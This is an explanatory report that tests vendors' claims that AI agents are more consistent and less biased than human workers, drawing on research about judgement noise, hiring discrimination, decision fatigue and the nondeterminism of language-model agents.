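# Are AI agents more consistent and less biased than human workers? The claims and the evidence

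## What is claimed, and what "consistent" and "unbiased" mean

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a browser, a database or program code. Companies sell agents for programming, sales, customer service and recruitment, often as "digital workers". Much of the advertising is about speed and price, but sellers sometimes also promise that an agent will work more consistently than a person, without tiredness, lapses or prejudice.

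The software company Cognition announced its programming agent Devin on March 12, 2024. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Wu (2024) called it "a tireless, skilled teammate". Devin solved 13.86% of the problems in a test drawn from real software projects, which was far above the previous best but too low to make it reliable. The sales software company 11x used similar language on February 6, 2026, when Sultan (2026) wrote in *Digital Workers* that such agents run "without breaks, vacation, or shift changes" and that error rates fall "through consistent execution".

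Sellers of hiring tools make stronger claims. Eightfold launched its AI Interviewer, which questions job applicants and scores their answers, on October 8, 2025 (Eightfold, 2025). The product page, *Meet AI Interviewer*, promises "the same objective standards to every candidate, reducing decision fatigue" and a workforce "no longer limited by time, bias, or geography". Another version of the page says "eliminating" instead of "reducing", which is a much larger claim. Eightfold's guide from early 2026, *AI hiring tools for small businesses*, advertises "bias-free interviews". Eightfold also says that recruiters make the final decisions and that an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias.

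### How a language model reaches a decision

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to estimate which word is likely to come next. When a user gives it a job application and asks for an assessment, it computes a probability for every possible next word (strictly, every next piece of a word). The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

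A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters each pick. If the model assigns word *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, then at temperature *T* the probability of that word is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose only two words are possible, "advance" and "reject", and at temperature 1 their probabilities are 60% and 40%. Raising the temperature to 2 brings them closer together, at 55% and 45%. Lowering it to 0.5 pulls them apart, to 69% and 31%. At zero the software simply takes the most probable word, so the applicant advances every time. At temperature 1 the same applicant, with the same file, fails in four runs out of ten. Setting the temperature to zero makes the answer steady, but the model is no surer than before, and the employer no longer sees how close the decision was. (Even at zero, repeated runs can differ somewhat for technical reasons.)

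An agent goes through this process many times in one task. The model writes an instruction, such as a database query. The software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model works from next. A different search term at the second step can bring up different documents, which can lead to a different conclusion at the twentieth.

After a model has learned from text, developers give it alignment training before releasing it. This is meant to make the model follow instructions and the developer's stated values, for example by not judging applicants by race. An aligned agent is an agent whose model has had such training, whether or not the training worked.

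### The scholarly case for rules

The advertisers are repeating an argument that psychologists have made for seventy years. Eightfold, for example, says that its tool "removes variability from interviewer judgment".

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula. The formula did as well or better in every study (Grove and Meehl, 1996, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*). The formulas were often crude. In the earliest comparison, published in 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess used the records of 3,000 Illinois parolees to count how many of 21 favourable factors each man had. Three prison psychiatrists who judged the same men were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting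 who would fail, and they left a sizable fraction of cases undecided.

Grove and Meehl then reported on 136 studies, on matters from medical diagnosis to business bankruptcy. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two methods were about equal in 64, and the experts were clearly more accurate in 8. A clear difference meant a gap about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information used in the formula and more, so the comparison, if anything, favored them.

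The psychologist Daniel Kahneman attributed most of the success of crude formulas to their lack of noise, meaning unwanted variation among judgements of the same case. Kahneman (2019), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*, described an experiment in which researchers ask clinicians for a large number of predictions, then fit a simple equation to each clinician's answers. Although the equation is built only to imitate the clinician, it predicts the outcome better than the clinician does. It uses no information that the clinician lacks, and Kahneman's explanation is that it applies the clinician's own policy without the noise. He concluded that organisations should replace people with algorithms whenever they can.

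Kahneman developed the argument with Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in their 2021 book *Noise*. Sunstein puts it most bluntly in *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022), where he says that algorithms "eliminate noise" and to that extent prevent unequal treatment and reduce errors. His favourite example is an algorithm that estimates the risk of releasing defendants on bail. He explains in *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023) that the strictest judges are strict with everyone, not only with the riskiest defendants. If they were strict only with the riskiest, they could achieve the same reduction in crime while jailing 48.2% as many people.

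### Why a language model is not a rule

All of this evidence concerns procedures that return the same output when given the same problem twice. Grove and Meehl counted a method as mechanical if its predictions were "precisely reproducible", and MIT Sloan's *Should algorithms be in the driver's seat?* reports that Kahneman rested his case on the same property in 2018. Burgess's count has that property. It also has a second, less often noticed property: the parolee's name cannot affect the result, because it is not one of the items counted.

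A language model has neither by default. Chance can enter the choice of every word. And the model works from the whole file, including the name at the top, the order of the documents and the turn of phrase in the covering letter, any of which may shift the probabilities. An agent that forms an overall impression of a file and then scores it is closer to Meehl's clinician than to his formula. (An agent can also write a formula in program code and apply it to every case. The old evidence does cover that part of its work.)

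Vendors present the same difference as a selling point. Salesforce's *What Is a Digital Worker?* says digital workers are accurate and consistent because they follow "precise instructions", but it also says that, unlike older automation, a digital worker "doesn't just follow a script". The research on reproducible rules supports the claim of accuracy and consistency only for software that does follow a script.

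Lawyers have raised a broader objection, which applies to any system that learns from examples. *Noise* treats all mechanical decision-making, from one-line rules to AI, as free of noise. According to *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review in the *Michigan Law Review*, this overlooks where a learned model gets its rules. Programmers write the rules of a traditional program, whereas a learned model derives its rules from data, often from past human decisions, along with whatever noise and prejudice those decisions contained. For example, a model trained only on the sentences given by the harshest judges will be harsh to everyone.

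The objection is partly about terminology. Once trained, a simple scoring model returns the same score for the same input, so the review allows that one might call it noiseless. In that case, the noise among the judges has become a steady error in the model. Whether that is an improvement depends on the sizes of the noise and the steady error, and there is a standard way to compare them.

Kahneman was more careful about AI than his slogan suggests. In an interview with The Conversation about *Noise*, he said that AI was not ready for many of the areas where people now use judgement.

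### What consistency buys

*Noise* illustrates the two kinds of error with a person who tries to time five ten-second laps on a stopwatch without looking at it. The laps will vary in length, and that scatter is noise. If they also average eleven seconds, the extra second is statistical bias, which is the average error of a set of judgements in one direction.

Write *e* for the error of a single judgement, *b* for the average error and *d* for the distance of that judgement's error from the average, so that *e* = *b* + *d*. Squaring gives *e*² = *b*² + 2*bd* + *d*². Averaged over all the judgements, the middle term disappears, because the distances from an average always sum to zero. What remains is

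mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. Both parts count equally, and a reduction in one does nothing to the other.

Suppose five people and an AI system assess an insurance claim whose correct value is 100. The AI system always gives the same answer.

| Assessor | Valuations | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 80, 95, 100, 110, 125 | 2 | 15.0 | 230 |
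| AI system | 115 every time | 15 | 0 | 225 |

The people's answers vary widely but are almost right on average, which gives an error of 230 (4 + 226). The AI system gives the same answer every time, but that answer is 15 too high, so its error is 225 (225 + 0), only about 2% lower. If it always answered 105, its error would be 25, and if it always answered 120, its error would be 400. A perfectly consistent assessor has a lower error than this panel only if its answer is within about 15 of the truth.

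Averaging independent judgements reduces noise but does not reduce bias. If an insurer averaged the judgements of five such people for each claim, the noise term would fall from 226 to about 45, and the total error to about 49. Five runs of the AI system would still average 115, the same as a single run. Over a thousand similar claims, the people would overpay by a total of about 2,000 and the system by 15,000.

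Consistency has a benefit that squared error doesn't measure. With the human panel, a claimant's payment depends on who picks up the file, so two people with identical claims may receive 80 and 125. The AI system pays both 115. Sunstein's point about unequal treatment holds here even though the gain in accuracy is negligible. A court or a benefits office might reasonably accept some loss of accuracy in order to treat identical claims alike.

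Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein distinguish three kinds of noise: differences in general severity between judges ("level noise"), each judge's lasting quirks about certain kinds of case ("stable pattern noise") and the effects of mood or moment ("occasion noise"). An organisation that sends every case to one model has no differences between judges, because it has only one judge. But the model's judgments may still vary from run to run, which is the counterpart of occasion noise, and its lasting quirks now affect every case of the relevant kind.

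Noise is easier to measure than bias, as Kahneman stressed at the event that MIT Sloan reported. Anyone can measure noise by running a case twice and comparing the answers. Measuring statistical bias requires knowing the right answer, and for a job applicant whom nobody hired there may never be one. A vendor can therefore demonstrate consistency with little effort, and a buyer can easily mistake the demonstration for evidence of accuracy.

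### Three things called bias

Besides statistical bias, "bias" can mean group bias, which is different treatment of otherwise identical cases because of a signal of race, gender, age or another group. This is usually what people mean when they worry about biased hiring. Psychologists also use the word for cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. One example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number that a person has just seen pulls their estimate towards it.

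A system can have one kind of bias without having another. For example, an insurer's software might value every claim worth 100 at 110 if the claimant is a man and at 90 if she is a woman. With equal numbers of men and women, its average error is zero, so it has no statistical bias. The formula above counts its entire mean squared error of 100 as noise, even though none of it is random. The *Michigan Law Review* piece makes a related criticism of *Noise*: if some judges are harsher to defendants of colour, the book's scheme can classify their prejudice as stable pattern noise. A low overall error or a small bias term is not evidence of equal treatment unless it is calculated separately for each group.

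Cognitive bias is a separate kind of bias. Sunstein argues that judges do poorly with the riskiest defendants because of what he calls Current Offense Bias, a tendency to give too much weight to the present charge. This is a mistake about evidence, and a judge could make it equally with defendants of every race. Sunstein argues that algorithms can counteract such mistakes because they rely on statistical predictors instead of mental shortcuts. He accepts that they can also encode discrimination, either because their inputs reflect it or because the outcome they predict does. His argument about mental shortcuts is weaker for language models, because they learn from human-written text that reflects those shortcuts.

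### The price of the word "bias-free"

In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, acted against IntelliVision, a Californian company whose facial recognition software lets people unlock home security systems. IntelliVision had advertised, without defining bias, that the software performed with "zero gender or racial bias". The FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for this. The case ended in a settlement, so no court tested the allegations. The software was not an agent, but the FTC's reasoning carries over easily to agents.

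The *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) sets out that reasoning. IntelliVision's software had substantially different error rates by sex and race, both for accepting the wrong face (false positives) and for rejecting the right one (false negatives). Ferguson declined to define bias as unequal error rates. He wrote that other definitions might consider the developers' intentions, the care they took in training, or whether a disparity reflects some underlying reality, and he called the question open to philosophical and political dispute. But because IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, the company had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation a consumer might give it, including equal error rates, which the software did not have.

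This is one commissioner's opinion, though it rests on FTC policy statements from 1984. It is hard on sellers because a claim can be true under one reasonable interpretation and false under another. The *Michigan Law Review* piece describes a risk assessment tool that American courts used. Its maker said the predictions were equally accurate for Black and white defendants, while the news organisation ProPublica found that the tool labelled Black defendants high-risk much more often. Under this opinion, a seller who had promised "no bias" would have had to justify the promise in both senses.

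"Bias-free interviews" is similarly ambiguous. It might mean that every applicant gets the same questions, that changing the name on an application doesn't change the score, that the tool advances men and women at equal rates, or that it is equally likely to overlook a good candidate from any group. A structured interview meets the first definition by design, but it may not meet the other three.

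The settlement also bars IntelliVision from claiming a lack of bias unless it relies on tests that qualified people have conducted objectively, using methods that experts in the field generally accept (Federal Register, *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment*, 2024). The company must keep records of those tests, including any information that contradicts the results. The order runs for 20 years, and the FTC finalized it by a 5–0 vote.

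Ferguson now chairs the commission, which is still interested in such promises. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a draft policy about companies that secretly steer their AI systems' answers for ideological ends. The draft targets different conduct, but it also starts from what companies promise. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) notes that it quotes AI companies' own marketing as evidence of those promises.

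### The claim in parts

By Ferguson's standard, "more consistent and less biased" contains several claims, and each needs its own test. Only some of these tests require a known right answer.

| Part of the claim | How to test it | Right answer needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent repeats its own decisions | Run the same case many times | No |
| Irrelevant details do not change its decisions | Alter only a detail that should not matter, such as the order of the options | No |
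| Its work does not decline over a long task | Compare the quality of early and late work | Yes |
| It treats groups alike | Alter only the signal of race, gender or age | No |
| Its errors fall equally on all groups | Compare error rates group by group | Yes |
| Its steady answers are also correct | Compare its answers with known values or outcomes | Yes |

Passing the test in one row is little evidence of passing the others. For example, the insurer's software that paid men 110 and women 90 would pass the first row perfectly. Because "more" and "less" are comparisons, every row also requires measuring people doing the same work.

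## How consistent, fair and tired human workers are

People who claim that AI agents are more consistent and fairer than human workers usually don't say how inconsistent or unfair human workers are. Researchers have strong evidence that professionals disagree about identical cases and that employers treat job applicants differently by race. The evidence that people make worse decisions as the working day goes on is much weaker.

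### How a noise audit works

In a noise audit, an organisation asks several professionals to judge the same case independently and compares their answers. Kahneman became interested in noise through an audit at an insurance company, where about 50 underwriters (the specialists who set the price of a policy) each priced the same cases. In remarks quoted by Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman said the company had invented the cases but made them completely realistic. The cases involved insuring financial firms against fraud, a routine and expensive kind of business.

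To express the disagreement as one number, Kahneman imagined picking two underwriters at random, taking the difference between their prices and dividing it by the average of the two:

difference = |*a* − *b*| / ((*a* + *b*) / 2)

If one underwriter asks for $8,000 and another for $14,000, the difference is $6,000, the average is $11,000 and the result is 55%.

Kahneman told Freakonomics that the company's executives expected a difference of about 10%, such as prices of roughly $10,450 and $11,550. *How noisy is your company?* (2021), a strategy+business review of *Noise*, puts the median difference at 55% among the underwriters and 43% among the claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out. One senior executive estimated that noise in underwriting cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars a year, because it lost customers when its prices were too high and money when they were too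 low.

A second company, an investment firm, copied the method and got a similar result, as Sibony explained in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*. The firm asked all its analysts to value one business from the same accounts. They were supposed to use the same methods, but any two analysts' valuations differed by 44% on average. Hiring is noisy too. According to strategy+business, the chance that two interviewers will give the same candidate similar ratings is 62 to 65%.

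Disagreement on this scale can go unnoticed for years. Usually only one underwriter prices each policy, so nobody sees what a colleague would have charged. Meetings do not reveal much either. In Sibony's example, a group is asked to forecast inflation. If the boss speaks first, the others move towards the boss's figure, and the group never learns how much its members' original forecasts differed.

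### Judges sentencing the same defendants

The audits of American federal judges are larger and more detailed. Partridge and Eldridge (1974), in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, sent case files to 50 judges in the federal courts of New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Twenty of the files came from real cases, chosen to represent the courts' usual work. In the case with the heaviest sentences, the most lenient judge gave 3 years in prison and the harshest gave 20 years and a $65,000 fine. The disagreement went well beyond these two judges. Of the 45 sentences the researchers could rank in that case, twelve were for 15 years or more and twelve were for 8 years or less.

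In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges also disagreed about whether to imprison the defendant at all. In one of these cases, the median sentence was three years' probation, but one judge imposed three years in prison.

The judges were sentencing from files, which is easier than sentencing a person, and they knew that nobody would serve these terms. Parole also reduced the differences in practice. In the case with the 3-year and 20-year sentences, the defendant could have been paroled after one year under the shorter sentence and after six years and eight months under the longer one. Partridge and Eldridge still thought the experiment was a reasonably good approximation of what happened in court.

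A national survey followed in 1979. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, interviewed 264 federal judges and analysed the answers of 208. Each judge sentenced the same 16 invented offenders, all guilty of bank robbery or fraud, on the basis of seven facts such as age, criminal record and the sum of money involved. The average prison term was seven years. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in prison terms came from the cases and how much from the judges:

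| Source of the variation in prison terms | Share |
|---|---|
| The case itself | 45% |
| The judge's general severity | 21% |
| The judge's reaction to particular features of a case | about 23% |
| Other combinations of factors | about 11% |

The two rows about the judge add up to about 44%, so a defendant's sentence depended nearly as much on the judge as on the offence and the offender. *Noise* calls a judge's general severity "level noise" and a judge's reactions to particular features "stable pattern noise". The largest of those reactions was to the type of crime, because judges disagreed about how serious bank robbery is compared with fraud. They also disagreed about what punishment is for, and when interviewers asked for the main goal of a sentence, a majority named the same goal in only 3 of the 16 cases.

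A real judge has far more than seven facts, and the judges might have agreed more with more information. Clancy and colleagues raised this possibility but pointed to earlier research in which people deciding on sentences and parole relied on no more than about five factors.

Partridge and Eldridge found very few judges who were consistently severe or consistently lenient. Almost all were relatively severe in some cases and relatively lenient in others. For example, the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines, notes that some judges in the study treated drug traffickers leniently and white-collar offenders harshly, while others did the reverse. Making a court's harshest judges more lenient would therefore not remove most of the noise.

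Sentences in real cases show the same kind of disagreement. TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, analysed more than 370,000 federal cases from 2007 to 2011 for its report *Surprising Judge-to-Judge Variations Documented In Federal Sentencing*. It found that typical sentences for similar cases could differ greatly between judges in the same district. The cases were not identical, so differences between them may explain some of the variation, a problem the experiments avoid.

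Noise also depends on the rules people work under. According to strategy+business, sentences became much more uniform after a 1984 act of Congress led to mandatory sentencing ranges, and the disparity doubled after the Supreme Court made the ranges advisory in 2005. A fair comparison would therefore test an agent with detailed instructions against people with the same instructions.

### The same person, twice

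All the figures so far compare different people, so none measures occasion noise, the variation in one person's judgments. Clancy and colleagues illustrate the difference with invented judges who sentence identical cases at three different times. One gives 3, 4 and 2 years, and another gives 5 years every time. The second judge is perfectly consistent, but a defendant would get a shorter sentence, on average, from the first.

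Their survey measured only the differences between judges, as did the 1974 study. Variation within one person is harder to measure, because people tend to remember a case and repeat their earlier answer. Researchers have to present the case again without the person recognising it. Some have done this with fingerprint examiners, who sometimes changed their opinion when they saw the same prints weeks later, according to a review in strategy+business. The review also gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same X-ray differently on different days.

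Anyone comparing people with agents has to separate the variation within one worker from the variation between workers. Running an agent twice on one file is like giving one underwriter the same file twice. The 55% is the difference between two underwriters, so an agent whose prices vary by 20% from run to run might still be less consistent than a single underwriter. But the insurance company's customers cannot choose who prices their policy, so the 55% is the relevant figure for them. If one agent did all the pricing, a variation of 20% would be a large improvement for them, provided the prices were about right.

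### Fictitious job applications

Economists measure group bias in hiring by sending employers fictitious applications with similar qualifications. They randomly give each application a name common among Black Americans or one common among white Americans. Other differences even out over many applications, so if employers contact one group more often, the names must be the reason. This method is called a paired-name audit, and the difference in contact rates is called the callback gap.

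Bertrand and Mullainathan made the method famous with *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), for which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Employers called back nearly 10% of the applicants with white-sounding names and about 6.5% of those with Black-sounding names, so applicants with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), who have since run the same kind of test on language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, put the gap in the 2004 study at about 3.2 percentage points.

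In the largest experiment of this kind, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest companies in the United States (*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, 2022). They applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county, and sent four pairs of applications to each job. With so many applications per company, they could measure the gap for individual employers, which earlier experiments could not do.

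Within 30 days, employers contacted 24% of the applicants. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or about 9% of the contact rate for Black applicants. (Gao and colleagues cite a figure of 1.6 points from the same experiment, which allows for differences between employers and occupations.)

Most of the fall from 50% to 9% comes from a rise in the overall contact rate, which nearly tripled and so made any given gap proportionally smaller. The gap itself shrank by only about a third, from 3.2 to 2.1 percentage points. The two experiments also covered different employers. Kline and colleagues suggest that very large companies may be less biased than others, so we can't tell from these results how much American employers in general have changed.

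The gap also varied widely between companies. Across the 108 companies, its standard deviation was 1.9 points, almost as large as the average gap. Most companies showed mild discrimination, but a few showed a great deal, and the worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a statistical threshold at which they would expect about one of the 23 to be a false alarm.

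On average, employers contacted men and women equally often, but the gender gaps varied even more between companies than the racial gaps did, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. Some companies preferred men and others preferred women, so an audit that measured only the average would have found no gender discrimination. The contact rate was 0.6 percentage points lower for applicants whose graduation dates made them over 40.

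Large companies already used screening software, so people may not have made these decisions. Kline and colleagues could not observe the hiring process, but the gaps varied little between the outside firms that ran the companies' hiring websites, which suggests that screening algorithms did not cause the differences between companies. Companies that contacted applicants from a few central telephone numbers had much smaller gaps than companies where many offices made the calls, so how a company organises its recruiting may matter a good deal.

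These experiments cover only the first stage of hiring, mostly for junior jobs, and a name may suggest social class as well as race. But they assigned names to applicants at random, so hidden differences in qualifications cannot explain the results. This makes them some of the strongest evidence about human workers in this comparison.

But the experiment does not give a single human figure to compare agents with. An agent with a callback gap of one point in favour of white applicants would be less biased than the worst companies in the experiment, but more biased than a company that already treats applicants alike. A buyer would have to know its own gap to tell whether the agent would be an improvement.

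### Do people decide worse as the day goes on?

Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions is itself tiring, so after many of them people choose whatever is easy or safe. The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole hearings. In *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) found that judges were much more likely to grant parole early in the day or just after a food break. They attributed this to tired judges choosing the safe option, which is to keep the prisoner in prison.

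This explanation requires the order of the cases to be random, or close to it. If prisoners without a lawyer, who have weaker chances, tend to come last before each break, the success rate will fall before every break and recover afterwards even if the judges never tire. Other researchers have argued that the true effect was probably much smaller than it first appeared, and later studies of judges have had mixed results.

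Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) designed a test to avoid this problem in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They used records of 231,076 calls handled by 174 nurses at a Swedish telephone service, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care. The researchers preregistered the study. A journal accepted their analysis plan before they had access to the data, so they could not try several analyses and report the most striking one.

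The nurses' shifts overlap in the afternoon, so between 1 pm and 5 pm, nurses who had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls answered the phone alongside nurses who had worked for about 35 minutes and taken 4. Callers reached one group or the other more or less at random. If fatigue affects decisions, the nurses who had worked longer should have rated calls as more urgent, to be safe, and more often given the rating they usually gave to that type of call. The researchers made the same two predictions for the last calls before a break compared with the first calls after it.

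None of the four tests supported decision fatigue. In each, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect. That figure is less decisive than it sounds, partly because each test used only between 2,779 and 9,648 calls, a small part of the full data. The method also allowed in advance for very large effects, which tends to favor a finding of no effect. The estimated effects are more informative. Nurses near the end of their shift gave ratings 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale, too little to matter in practice. Before breaks, both measures moved slightly in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

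In the same records, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of callers at about 8 am, 19.3% at about 6 pm and 21.1% around midnight. Andersson and colleagues think the rise is more likely to come from different people calling at different hours, for example because ordinary clinics have closed. A researcher could easily have attributed it to decision fatigue, with tired nurses becoming more cautious.

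An earlier study of a similar service in Scotland, *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019), found a conflicting result for breaks. It covered about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses. The odds that a nurse would send the caller to another health professional the same day rose by 5.5% with each call since the nurse's last break, and by 49% over a typical stretch between two breaks. The time since the start of the shift made no significant difference. Neither study found that nurses' decisions changed much over a whole working day.

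Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, give a more favourable reading of the medical research. They found 82 relevant publications, 72 of them quantitative. Researchers had found a significant effect in 45% of the cases where they tested for decision fatigue, on matters such as diagnosis, prescribing and ordering tests. Maier, Powell and colleagues treat decision fatigue as real but poorly defined, and call for a clearer definition and better theories.

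The 45% of tests that reached significance is well above the 5% or so expected by chance if decision fatigue did not exist and every test were sound. But researchers in this field have rarely fixed their analysis in advance, and almost any change over a shift can be interpreted as fatigue, such as more prescriptions, fewer operations, or longer or shorter calls. This makes significant results easy to find. The preregistered study therefore deserves more weight than any single study in the review, although it covers only one service, where software guides the nurses through each call.

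The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Communications Psychology's *Peer Review File* shows that Maier and Julia Allan, another author of the review, refereed the plan for the Swedish study. They supported a preregistered test and proposed a stricter definition of a break, which the researchers adopted. They also asked the researchers to make clear that the effect in the parole study was very probably overestimated.

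### Lack of sleep

Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003), in *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, kept 48 healthy adults in a laboratory and limited how long they could sleep. After two weeks of six hours or less a night, the participants did as badly on tests of attention and memory as people who had gone up to two nights without sleep. Most were largely unaware of how far their performance had fallen, so an employer can't rely on tired staff to notice the problem and stop.

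The Swedish study does not contradict this, because its main comparison was between nurses on ordinary day shifts. Vendors who promise an agent that works without breaks or shift changes have a good argument when the alternative is a person at the end of a night shift or a week of short nights, but a weaker one when it is a rested person late in the afternoon. Eightfold's promise of "reducing decision fatigue" therefore concerns the human failing with the least evidence behind it. Its other promises concern variability and prejudice, which researchers have measured repeatedly with designs that leave little room for another explanation.

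## Does an agent give the same result twice?

Lack of sleep doesn't affect an AI agent, but two runs of the same agent on the same file can still produce different results. This variation, called occasion noise, is much easier to measure in software than in people, because researchers can restore the file, restart the agent with no memory of its first attempt, and count how often the results match.

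### Why identical requests produce different text

The simplest reason an agent's results vary is that the model chooses its words partly at random whenever its temperature setting is above zero. Users cannot always switch this randomness off. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that reasoning models, which produce intermediate working before they answer, have no temperature setting that users can change.

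The same request often produces different text even at temperature zero, where the text should be the same every time. This happens because computers round numbers to a fixed number of significant digits, so a total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. If a computer that keeps three digits adds 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 after each addition and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

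A model's probabilities come from an enormous number of such sums. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up the additions differently depending on the batch size, which can change from moment to moment. The same request can therefore produce very slightly different totals, and if two words are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one ranks higher.

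Engineers had usually blamed the processing chips, whose many cores can finish their parts of a calculation in an unpredictable order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, rejects that explanation. The company's engineers repeated one multiplication of the relevant kind a thousand times on the same chip and got the same result every time, but the result changed when they varied the size of the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also attributes the variation to batch size in SGLang, another widely used program for running models.

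Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 word pieces. At the 103rd, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City", so most of the differences must have come later. When the engineers made the order of additions independent of the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

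### From one word to a different strategy

Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, and a reader would hardly notice the difference. A changed word can matter more in an agent's work, because it may be part of a search or command that every later step depends on.

*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes three runs in which an agent using Claude Sonnet 5 had to decide what to do about a financial record with missing identifiers. In each run, the agent searched a list of earlier fixes. In one, it used a slightly different search term and found nothing. In the other two, it found an entry on 50 earlier cases that had been sent to a person for review. The agent made the same decision all three times, but in one run it did so without the most relevant piece of evidence.

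*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) covers 60,000 runs in which three models tried to solve problems from real software projects. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and these small differences grew into different strategies. An agent's score changed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers counted, and it still varied at temperature zero. An improvement of two or three points reported from a single run may therefore be due only to chance.

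*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found a similar pattern in office tasks such as searching email and arranging meetings. Six older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, attempted 19 tasks ten times each. When two runs differed, the first difference came in the first two steps 60% of the time. But these tasks usually took only two or three steps, so there were few later steps where runs could first differ.

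Developers can also change the model itself. Rabanser and colleagues point out that they do this often, and that an update can alter an agent's consistency in ways its accuracy does not reveal. If the product keeps its name and the developer doesn't announce the change, a customer may notice only that a familiar request now gets a different answer. A consistency test run before an update is therefore weak evidence about how the agent behaves afterward.

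### How researchers measure consistency

Most tests of agents count each run as either a success or a failure. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

and its outcome consistency is the average of this number over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, *p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 when *p* is one half. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)².

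Two other measures count only successes. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and the second, pass^k, is the chance that all *k* succeed. If the attempts are independent, then for a single task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ  and  pass^k = *p*ᵏ

and researchers again average over the tasks. (They can also estimate pass^k directly. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, then both runs succeed in 28 of the 45 possible pairs, so pass^2 is about 62%.)

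Suppose two agents each work on ten tasks. Agent A always solves nine of them and always fails the tenth. Agent B has a 90% chance of success on every task.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |
| pass@8 | 0.90 | almost 1 |
| pass^8 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

Both agents would get the same score on an ordinary test. An employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised should prefer Agent A, because a person can take over the one task it can't do, while Agent B may fail any task on any day. But if someone checks every result and can order another attempt, Agent B is the better choice, since it will eventually solve all ten tasks.

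### Fifteen models over two years

The most thorough study of agents' consistency so far comes from Princeton University. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

The agents worked on two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files or running code. In τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated airline customer and changes bookings or issues refunds. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. They ran every task five times. They set the temperature to zero for the models that allow it, so random word choice cannot explain the variation in those models.

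They also combined measures of an agent's consistency, the accuracy of its stated confidence and its ability to cope with altered conditions into an overall reliability score. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but this score rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

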